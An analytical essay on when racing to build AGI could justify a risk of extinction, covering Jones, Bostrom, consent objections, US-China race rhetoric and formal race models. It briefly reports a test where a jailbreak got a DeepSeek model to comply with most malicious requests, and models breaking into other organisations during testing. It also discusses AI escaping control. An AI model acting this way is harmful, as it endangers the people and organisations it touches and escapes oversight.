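When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent, because well-being has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. On Jones's scale, an average American life today is worth six a year and the ceiling is seven, so unlimited consumption adds only a sixth. If living standards would otherwise stay where they are, that gain would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would deliver about half of the gain anyway, after discounting later years, and this halves the justifiable risk. When γ is exactly 1, utility is logarithmic and has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would be worth any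 risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and he notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

Longer lives change the results far more than faster growth does. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 per cent, halving the death rate raises the cut-off from 4.9 to 29 per cent. The limit on how much consumption can add does not apply to extra years of life, which Jones describes as being "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Two people who agree on the danger can therefore reach very different cut-offs if one expects AGI to bring only wealth and the other expects it to cure ageing.

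Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the cut-off, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If it does not, the cut-off falls towards zero as that weight increases, because an endless future is at stake. If AI does lengthen lives, all later generations benefit too, and with infinite consumption and very little discounting the cut-off rises above 90 per cent, even when γ is 3. The cut-off is this high partly because welfare is added up across people. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, and Jones's utilitarian would accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction for it.

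Jones himself notes that his analysis leaves out some options, such as spending money to make AI safer or waiting until it is. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though many think extinction is worse. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow for pauses. Because of an error in the code, some of the best solutions had been missed. After Houlden corrected it in 2025, a pause was optimal in some cases.

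The more serious gap for the argument about control is that Jones's model has no builder. A planner decides for everyone and all share the growth equally, so nobody gains power over anyone else. Jones does point out that richer people should be less willing to risk their lives for higher consumption, because they gain less from it. If wealth were the whole prize, a billionaire founder should therefore be among the most cautious people in the world. One who knowingly accepts a large risk must expect something else from success, such as a longer life or the power to shape the future.

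### Bostrom's surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) bases its case for accepting risk mainly on the prospect of longer life. Bostrom's earlier work made the survival of future generations central, but this working paper considers only people now alive. He objects to comparing AGI with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player gambles for nothing. He argues that a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without treatment, as everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine.

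His first calculation again uses the threshold formula and measures value in years of life. The average person now has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33 per cent.

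The 97 per cent figure assumes that people do not discount the future and that they must launch now or never. Bostrom relaxes both assumptions later in the paper. If people discount future years at 3 per cent annually, a year of life four centuries away counts for almost nothing, and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 44 per cent on Bostrom's death rates. If they do not discount, but safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years when the risk today is 50 per cent, and about eight months when it is 20 per cent. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to roughly 19 per cent. If research halved the risk every year, it would be best to wait until it was a little over 3 per cent.

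Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first system capable of AGI exists, because researchers could then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. He accepts that a breakthrough against ageing achieved without AGI would justify a much longer delay. If ordinary medicine were about to raise life expectancy to 700 years, the justifiable risk would fall from 97 per cent to 50.

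In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers attacked the premise that only existing people matter. Bostrom wrote there that he would not call this the correct view, and that he was examining one part of a fuller ethics. One reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on any faint hope of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. The reader added that the paper's conclusion follows almost automatically once it assumes that only AI can bring immortality and that future people do not count. Another replied that most people do put their living relatives well ahead of distant descendants, and cited a survey in which respondents did not regard extinction as uniquely bad.

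The objection about earlier generations is a good reason not to use the 97 per cent as a guide for governments. It is weaker as a criticism of how individuals reason, because many people do think this way. The essay *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends running a substantial risk of extinction because extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen." A developer who believes that and hopes to live for a thousand years would accept a very high risk, even with no wish to rule.

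Bostrom's cut-off also concerns only deaths. He suggests that people might tolerate an even higher chance of building a misaligned superintelligence, perhaps up to 100 per cent, because such a system might not kill everyone. That leaves out catastrophes in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future, which anyone who values self-government will want to count as a loss.

### Why the builder accepts more than everyone else should

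Jones and Bostrom both ask what would be best for people in general, whereas a private builder asks what would be best for the builder. Suppose a builder worth 10 lives among a thousand bystanders worth 1.25 each. If everyone's interests are added up, the threshold for the whole group is about 20.6 per cent, only slightly above a bystander's. At a risk of 50 per cent, the builder expects to gain 4, while the bystanders together expect to lose 375. Risking their own life gives the builder some restraint that a factory owner upstream of a village does not feel, but the builder still leaves the other 1,000 lives out of the calculation.

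The law deals with smaller dangers by making whoever causes harm pay for it. If a factory must compensate the people it poisons, its owner has a reason to consider their losses. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay damages or receive them, so the threat of damages cannot deter the builder. Paying people beforehand would not work in the example either. Each bystander would accept a 50 per cent risk only if success were worth 2 to them rather than 1.25. Making up the difference of 0.75 for a thousand bystanders would take 750, but the builder could give up at most 8 before the gamble stopped being attractive.

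Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by weighing the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers people face while they wait. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger, he argues. Suppose a builder would accept a risk of up to 90 per cent but holds back because the risk is 95 per cent. If a new technique lowers the risk to 80 per cent, the builder launches, and a world that was safe from this builder now has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. Currie's *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) uses a formal model of a race to show that a rival can further widen the gap between the risk selfish actors should accept and the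 risk that is rational for humanity.

Private builders may accept less risk than the public would, because firms capture only part of the benefit of what they invent. A cure for cancer, for example, would be worth far more to patients than to the company that sold it. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. A healthy billionaire with no interest in power might well be more cautious than a dying patient would like.

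Power changes this because it often comes at other people's expense. If AGI makes everyone richer and cures their diseases, the bystander shares in the success. If it leaves one person or company in command of everybody else, success may be worse for the bystander than the status quo. If success is worth 0.8 to the bystander, for example, the threshold is below zero, so the bystander should oppose the project even if there is no chance of catastrophe. Bostrom mentions that participants in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but he does not take up the question in his paper. It is the main question when the builder wants control, because control over others raises the builder's threshold and lowers everyone else's.

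### The objection from consent

All these calculations assume that a good enough expected value makes a risk acceptable, which many people would deny. A surgeon who operates without the patient's consent does wrong even if the odds were good and the patient recovers. On the same view, a developer who exposes eight billion people to a one-in-ten chance of death wrongs them however large the benefits, because the developer has no right to gamble with their lives. Jan Kulveit raised a version of this objection with Bostrom, complaining that in the surgery comparison a utilitarian planner decides when to operate and the patient's preferences are ignored. He wrote that people want more than extra years of good health, such as happy lives for their children and a world they can understand.

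Human rights law provides another basis for the objection. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' obligation to regulate AI, starts from the right to life, which it treats as the core right from which the others derive. Such a right is meant to protect each person even when overriding it would benefit people on average.

Nobody can live without imposing some risk on others, so a rule against every risk imposed without consent would forbid almost everything. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and doctors vaccinate infants who are too young to agree, though vaccines very occasionally do serious harm. A less absolute objection could allow these risks and still apply to AGI. Drivers impose on one another roughly the risk they bear, the law limits their speed, and insurers pay the injured. A vaccine makes the infant safer overall, as trials have shown.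 AGI might also make each person safer overall if Bostrom's assumptions about medicine are right, but no trial has tested them, and a failed trial could itself cause the catastrophe.

A better reply is that leaving AGI unbuilt also affects people who have not agreed. Someone with a fatal illness might take a one-in-five risk for a cure, and a veto by the healthy would deny her that chance. How much this matters depends on whether failing to save people is as bad as killing them. In ordinary morality it usually is not, which is why a doctor may not kill one patient and use his organs to save two others. The sick person's claim is real, but it is easier to see as a reason to speed up medicine than as permission to endanger everyone else.

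Defenders of the gamble could also argue that people would agree to it if they understood the odds. Many might, but the argument is weak when somebody could simply ask them. In his answer to Kulveit, Bostrom instead said that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can help whoever decides. He also expected the actual decision about AI to come from processes that are not "morally optimal or maximally legitimate."

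Unanimous agreement among eight billion people is impossible, so consent would have to be collective. Legislatures already decide how much danger the public should bear from nuclear power stations and new drugs, and they could set a limit for AGI. Their vote would not bind foreigners or include the unborn, but it would take the choice of limit away from the person with the most to gain. Voting would take time, and people would keep dying of diseases that AGI might have cured, but a builder with no rival would not risk losing the prize by waiting.

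## Why would fear of a rival's victory justify more risk?

A builder with no rival loses only time by waiting. Many of the people building AGI think they can't wait, because somebody else will build it if they do. Altman reasoned this way about Google in 2015, and American officials and company heads now do the same about China. They weigh the danger of their own project against what would happen if the other side won, so a risk that would be reckless for a lone builder can look acceptable.

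### The case for winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would do decades of military research in a few years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead that large could mean. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while the Iraqis lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even let the leader find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be fired.

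Aschenbrenner also thinks a defeat could be permanent. Dictators have always had to worry about coups and uprisings, but one with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with robots that never disobey. He says his argument doesn't depend on Western values being better. He doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world in which people can still find and correct their mistakes.

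In 2024 he thought American laboratories were well ahead but that China could catch up. He argued that China could make adequate chips, had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and could steal the key algorithms from laboratories with poor security. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because, if a few months' lead could be decisive, a country that secretly broke the treaty might gain everything. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to get well ahead. Once its victory was beyond doubt, the coalition would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for agreeing to rules on safety and the spread of weapons.

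Dario Amodei proposed a similar plan the same year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy," democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly and deny adversaries the chips they need. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its opponents found it better to join than to compete. By June 2026 he saw higher stakes, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Any country that met the coalition's standards could join, and each member would keep authority over its own affairs.

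Both men fear that a dictator could use AI to dominate the world, but they describe their own side's aim in milder terms. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage," and that Amodei prefers "robust military superiority." The difference matters because a country can be militarily inferior for decades and still govern itself. In *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, Amodei's company, Anthropic, also questioned whether anyone can win outright, arguing that calling the competition a race gives a false impression of a finish line. If there is no finish line, a country that comes second might recover, so it is harder to justify a large risk of extinction to avoid coming second.

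The American government talks about victory more than it explains what victory would bring. In the preface to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The plan, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also compares the contest to the space race, which the United States won without gaining any power over how the Soviet Union was run. Trump's remark in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins is no more specific. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes a school of thought that would supply the missing explanation. It holds that moving faster than China matters most because the leader's values will spread by themselves.

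Chinese official statements mix ambition with complaints about exclusion. In 2017 the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the government opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to keep other countries from developing AI. A year later, Amodei proposed roughly that kind of group. The appeal for openness is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, since the country that is behind gains most from sharing. Anthropic reports that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with American forces and eventually surpass them.

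### How a rival changes the calculation

If a rival will go ahead anyway, a builder that waits gets whatever outcome the rival's project produces. Suppose the builder values its own victory at 1, the rival's victory at 0.4 and catastrophe at 0, and the rival's project carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. If the builder is sure to beat the rival by going ahead, building is worth 1 − p, where p is the risk of catastrophe from its own project. Building looks better as long as 1 − p exceeds 0.36, so the builder accepts a risk of up to 64 per cent.

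If both sides could leave AGI unbuilt, and that world were worth 0.9, the same builder would accept only a 10 per cent risk. The prize and the builder's attitude to danger are the same in both cases, so the threshold rises from 10 to 64 per cent only because the builder expects a worse outcome from holding back when a rival might win.

How much more risk a builder would accept depends on how bad the rival's victory would be and how dangerous the rival's project is. The table gives the highest risk that a builder sure of winning would accept.

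| Value of the rival's victory | Rival's risk is 10% | Rival's risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as the builder's own) | 10% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 80% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | any risk short of certainty | any risk short of certainty |

A builder that doesn't mind who wins should go ahead only if its own project is safer than the rival's. Being safer is the most defensible reason for a cautious laboratory to compete. A builder is willing to take a larger risk than the rival only because it believes the rival's victory would be worse than its own.

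No real builder can be sure of winning, and competition may make both sides careless. Suppose the builder has an even chance of winning, and that by racing it raises the rival's risk from 10 to 30 per cent. A win is worth 1 − p to the builder, and a loss is worth 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, so racing is worth 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.14. This is more than the 0.36 it would get by not racing as long as p is below 56 per cent. The threshold falls only from 64 to 56 per cent, even though the builder may lose and has made its rival more dangerous.

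At that limit, the total chance of catastrophe is 43 per cent, the average of 56 and 30. It would have been 10 per cent if the builder had waited. Somebody in Brazil who would live equally well under either winner faces more than four times the danger and gains nothing. Fear of a worse rival is a reason to accept that danger only for the two competitors and people who share their view of each other, and most of the world's people may not share it.

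A reliable agreement to halt changes the result. If the agreement is worth 0.9, a builder with an even chance of winning should accept it however safe its own project is, because racing would be worth only 0.64 even if that project carried no risk. A builder certain of victory would still prefer to race if its own risk were below 10 per cent. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether such an agreement is possible, which Aschenbrenner denies.

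### When a leader would spend its lead on safety

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also argue that a long lead would make the technology itself safer. In the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expects, the leader might need to stop for six months to check that it could trust its systems, or move much of its computing power to safety research. He argues that a country could do this with a lead of two years, but not with a lead of two months. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

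The argument is sound as far as it goes, because a developer needs a lead before it can use one to slow down. But a leader who could slow down would not necessarily want to. Suppose its system now carries a 30 per cent risk, and six months of work would halve that. Launching at once is worth 0.7, and launching after the pause is worth 0.85 if the leader still gets there first. If the rival overtakes it, the result is worth 0.36, as before. The leader should pause only if it thinks the chance of being overtaken is below about 31 per cent.

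A leader more afraid of its rival would be less willing to pause. If it thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as extinction, it should pause only when the chance of being overtaken is below 18 per cent. Aschenbrenner's argument has the leader give up some of its lead, but the more strongly someone believes his claim that defeat would be intolerable, the less they can be relied on to do this.

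A leader's confidence in its own system also makes it less willing to pause. If the leader puts its own risk at 5 per cent, and the pause would again halve it, pausing makes sense only when the chance of being overtaken is below about 4 per cent. A leader that underestimates the danger of its own system will therefore keep going when a better-informed one with the same lead would pause. To decide whether to pause, the leader must also know how far ahead it is, but a rival has good reason to hide its best work.

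A pause would be most useful while AI was improving fastest, but that is also when a rival could gain the most if the leader paused for a few months. According to Aschenbrenner, a few months during an intelligence explosion could separate systems roughly as capable as people from far more capable ones.

A country can also have a much longer lead than any of its companies. The United States could be two years ahead of China while Anthropic was only weeks ahead of OpenAI. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI would pass it, and the country would still be in front but no safer. To use a national lead for safety, the leading companies would have to stop together, or the government would have to make them. The three recommendations in Anthropic's May paper are to close loopholes in chip controls, stop Chinese companies from copying American models, and promote American AI abroad. All three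 would lengthen or entrench the American lead, but none would require anyone to use it for safety. In the good outcome Anthropic imagines for 2028, the lead is still growing.

A country can get ahead in AI by building faster or by slowing its rival down, and concern for safety supports the second approach much more strongly. If American companies build faster, they reach dangerous systems sooner and have less time to prepare. Restricting China's access to chips can widen the gap without bringing those systems any closer. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. But if the leader keeps building at full speed with the controls in place, its lead grows without it becoming any more cautious.

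Neither Aschenbrenner nor Anthropic gives an example of a developer that used its lead in this way. Aschenbrenner's historical precedent is nuclear weapons, where the United States offered help with peaceful uses in exchange for promises not to build bombs. That exchange did happen, but not while the United States was far ahead. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had the bomb, and the Soviet Union had helped negotiate the text. The United States had also made an offer in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, but that offer failed.

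### Can anyone stop the rival?

Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty have some basis. He points out that the arms control of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained much by cheating. An agreement to have no superintelligence would be more like an agreement to have no nuclear weapons, under which a country that secretly built a few could threaten everyone else. Such an agreement would need very good verification if a short lead is as decisive as he thinks, but if it is less decisive, countries would have less reason both to cheat and to race.

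Even a moderate chance that the rival will show restraint considerably weakens the case for racing. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival will hold back if the builder does. Waiting is then worth 0.63, halfway between 0.9 for a rival fully bound by a treaty and 0.36 for an unstoppable one. A builder sure of winning should therefore accept a risk of only 37 per cent, instead of the 64 per cent it should accept against an unstoppable rival.

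Anthropic's own evidence suggests that outsiders can at least delay China. The company cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and it says China has stayed close to the United States by using smuggled chips and foreign data centres and by copying American models. It said the American lead in May was "at least several months." Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from tighter controls, but if its claims are right, they weaken the argument that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does. A rival that depends on American chips and models would also slow down, at least for a while, if the United States stopped improving them.

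Delaying China is different from stopping it, and one laboratory that stopped alone might achieve little. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes that view to Anthropic too, and reports that any meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in both countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification. Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down in September 2026, but his company's paper in May had offered only two futures, a commanding American lead or near parity with China. It did not offer an agreement to slow down as a third. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a ChinAI newsletter essay about the paper, accuses the company of holding unquestioned beliefs and being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

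### How bad would the rival's victory be?

The value of 0.4 for the rival's victory in the example stands for several largely unrelated fears. One is repression within China. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the state has used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring against ethnic minorities, and warns that AI could remove the need for human enforcers. This is a strong reason to fear for people in China. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay first published in Current Affairs, argues that it is a poor reason for Americans to fear for themselves, and that they should ask whether a state is aggressive abroad, not whether it is autocratic at home.

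The objection correctly separates the two, but an autocracy with no ambitions beyond its borders might acquire some if conquest became easy. Aschenbrenner cites the threat to Taiwan and Beijing's wish for a world order centred on China, though he admits that he does not know the Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone. His argument requires only a substantial chance that it would not leave them alone, but that chance should lower the value of a Chinese victory by less than certainty would.

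Another fear is that China would be more careless. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a US government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to get round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The test shows criminals could misuse the Chinese model more easily. It is much weaker evidence about whether a Chinese superintelligence would escape its makers' control, and American laboratories admitted in the summer of 2026 that their own models had broken into other organisations during testing.

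Some people also care about the very distant future. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that a world led by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would give most beings reasonable welfare but miss far greater value by cutting off moral progress. The loss could be astronomical if civilisation spread through space. A tolerable world might then be worth only 0.01 of the best future, and a builder sure of winning would accept a 99 per cent risk to prevent it. Hardly anyone living in that tolerable world would accept that trade. The conclusion also requires great confidence that one's own side would do better over millions of years.

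### Trust in one's own side

Setting the value of one's own victory at 1 assumes that whoever holds the power will use it well. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both doubt this. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will give its holders the power to crush dissent, and that anyone would find it hard to resist using that power. He puts his hope in the American constitution. Amodei writes that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he lists both a dictator and a "rogue corporate actor" among those who might use it to take over the world.

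Suppose there is an even chance that a builder's own victory will turn out no better than the rival's. That victory is then worth 0.7 instead of 1, and a builder sure of winning should accept a risk of at most 49 per cent. The struggle over control of OpenAI in 2017 suggests that this worry is plausible.

Amodei wants safeguards against such an outcome. He would make autonomous weapons answer to courts and legislatures, forbid their use against Americans at home, and close the loophole that lets the government buy and analyse private data in bulk. The Decoder summarises his position as being that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic opponents. The same article notes that Anthropic has a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and a partnership with Palantir, which helps American immigration authorities track migrants. Current Affairs accuses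 Amodei of handing terrible power to the world's most lethal military under a president who had just invaded another country.

The difficulty exists whether or not that description of the president is accurate. Amodei's safeguards are mostly proposals, while the race they are meant to make safe is already under way. Anyone who would support an American victory only with those safeguards in place has a reason to want them passed before then. But a builder who expects to win in a year or two may put them off until afterwards, when the government or company that holds the power will have less need to accept limits on it.

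### The same argument in Beijing

The same argument applies to America's rivals. A Chinese official who reads Aschenbrenner will find him arguing that the United States should aim for a lead large enough to destroy China's nuclear forces without serious losses, and should negotiate only after victory is certain. The official could reasonably conclude that an American victory is worth 0.4 to China, or less. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, another forum post, compares China's position to the Soviet Union's if America had begun to build a device that could shoot down every Soviet missile. It predicts that Beijing will take even extreme measures before it loses its deterrent. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since he expects both sides to be strongly tempted to strike each other's computing clusters before falling behind for good.

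*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that by presenting AI as a national struggle for survival, Aschenbrenner helps bring about the dangerous race he describes. One former researcher's essays probably have a small effect by themselves. But China will find it harder to ignore official American plans for dominance and restrictions on Chinese chips, and American officials will see whatever China does in response as evidence that they were right to hurry.

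Suppose each side values its own victory at 1 and the other's at 0.4, has an even chance of winning, and takes a 30 per cent risk because it is racing. Each then expects 0.49. If it waited while the other built alone at a more careful 10 per cent risk, it would expect only 0.36, so both race. A reliable halt would give each of them 0.9. A country that cheated on the halt by building alone at the same 10 per cent risk would also get 0.9, so it would gain nothing by cheating. In this example, each side will accept the greater danger if it expects the other to build, even if it has no wish to dominate the other.

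## What do formal models of the race predict?

So far the danger of each project has been a given. Real developers choose how careful to be, and their choice depends on what they expect their competitors to do. Several economists and philosophers have built models of this choice. Each model specifies the players, their options and what every outcome is worth to them. The modelers then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own. The models represent the prize as a number, so a player who wants to rule the world and one who wants to sell software behave the same way if they value winning equally.

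### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

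A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team's payoff is 1 minus its enmity, e, which measures how much it dislikes a rival's victory. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A builder who values a rival's victory at 0.4, as in the earlier examples, has an enmity of 0.6.

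Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, neither knows its own or the other's capability, and both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Winning is worth 0.8 more than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.008. The cut also makes its AI slightly more dangerous in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore makes the cut, and so does its rival. They keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut would be equal. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions.

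Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose a safety level of μ/(e × n), where μ is the maximum capability, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. If the result is 1 or more, they choose full safety. With two teams and a maximum capability of 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.6 cuts the risk of disaster from 50 to 17 per cent, and lowering it to 0.5 removes the risk. Doubling the maximum capability while enmity stays at 1 also removes the risk, because skill then has more effect on who wins and a team gains less by cutting safety. Having five teams instead of two raises the risk from 50 to 80 per cent. Each team is then less likely to win, so it suffers less often from its own carelessness, but cutting safety improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

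### When knowing more is dangerous

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that better-informed teams could be more dangerous. The table uses their formulas to show the chance of disaster in a race between two teams.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
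| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because its rival could then catch up only by giving up all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. If the leader chose 0.4, the rival could catch up with a safety level of 0.1 and have some chance of success. Two teams with almost equal capabilities therefore take almost no precautions. In late 2026 the best released models are close in capability, which would be the most dangerous position in this version of the race.

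When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risk. Adding teams can then make the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

These results depend on the assumption that even the smallest lead settles the race. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) assumed instead that a higher score only improves a competitor's odds. In their model, competitors compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close. When small leads matter less, the first effect is stronger, and public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge. The model also includes danger from the losers'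 systems. The overall risk rises as it depends more on the losers, partly because weaker competitors take more risks and partly because each competitor leaves safety to the others.

### Racing for something not worth having

The teams in the 2013 model have no budgets, so it cannot show what happens when developers get more money or computing power. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn gave each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

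When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction of those resources into speed, and the chance that AGI brings catastrophe rises. At a critical number of firms, this chance becomes so high that the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for the firm that does so. Firms keep racing even above this number.

A simple example shows how that can be rational. Suppose a working AGI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the other firms, a catastrophe is worth -3 to every firm, and a world without AGI is worth 0. Winning is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below 25 per cent. If three firms compete and the chance is 20 per cent, the winner expects to gain 0.2. If more firms enter and the chance rises to 30 per cent, the winner expects to lose 0.2, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI at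 the same risk expects to lose 0.9, so it would still rather win. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms in this position may support regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. That would explain how company heads can ask for rules while investing billions in the race. But a firm that expected to profit from AGI might also ask for rules if the rules kept new competitors out.

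Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical size, but more dangerous if it is above. One explanation is that below the critical size, a firm expects to benefit from AGI, so it hurries partly to have it sooner. When every firm has more resources, AGI is coming soon anyway, so the firm can put more into safety. Above the critical size, a firm expects AGI to harm it, which gives it some reason to go slowly and delay AGI. But if well-funded rivals are about to build it, going slowly gains very little time, so the firm might as well try to win.

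Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a similar result about the number of firms using a model in which each new laboratory brings its own computing power. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get through this period and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Two take about 28 months and run a 53 per cent risk. If a common rule held all three to the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the numbers as illustrative.

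Gan also estimates how much of the racing comes from the prize. A laboratory in the model hurries both because speed improves its odds of winning and because it bears only part of the danger it adds. If arriving early no longer improved anyone's odds, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. If the prize stayed but each laboratory counted all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 per cent. The prize's share therefore depends on which cause Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44 per cent if the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75. These shares don't measure how strongly the prize attracts real laboratories, because Gan assumed that laboratories put half their computing power into research and then set the importance of arriving early to match.

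### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the last step of the race, when two players must each decide whether to deploy AGI or let the other do it first. Let V be the value of a working AGI, π (pi) the probability that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the second player gets nothing from the first one's success, the payoffs are:

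First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D

A player deploys when the first payoff is larger than the second. Both include the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out, and the player deploys when V is greater than I/π. If I is 10 and π is 0.8, the player deploys when V is greater than 12.5, whether the loss from a catastrophe, D, is 100 or a million.

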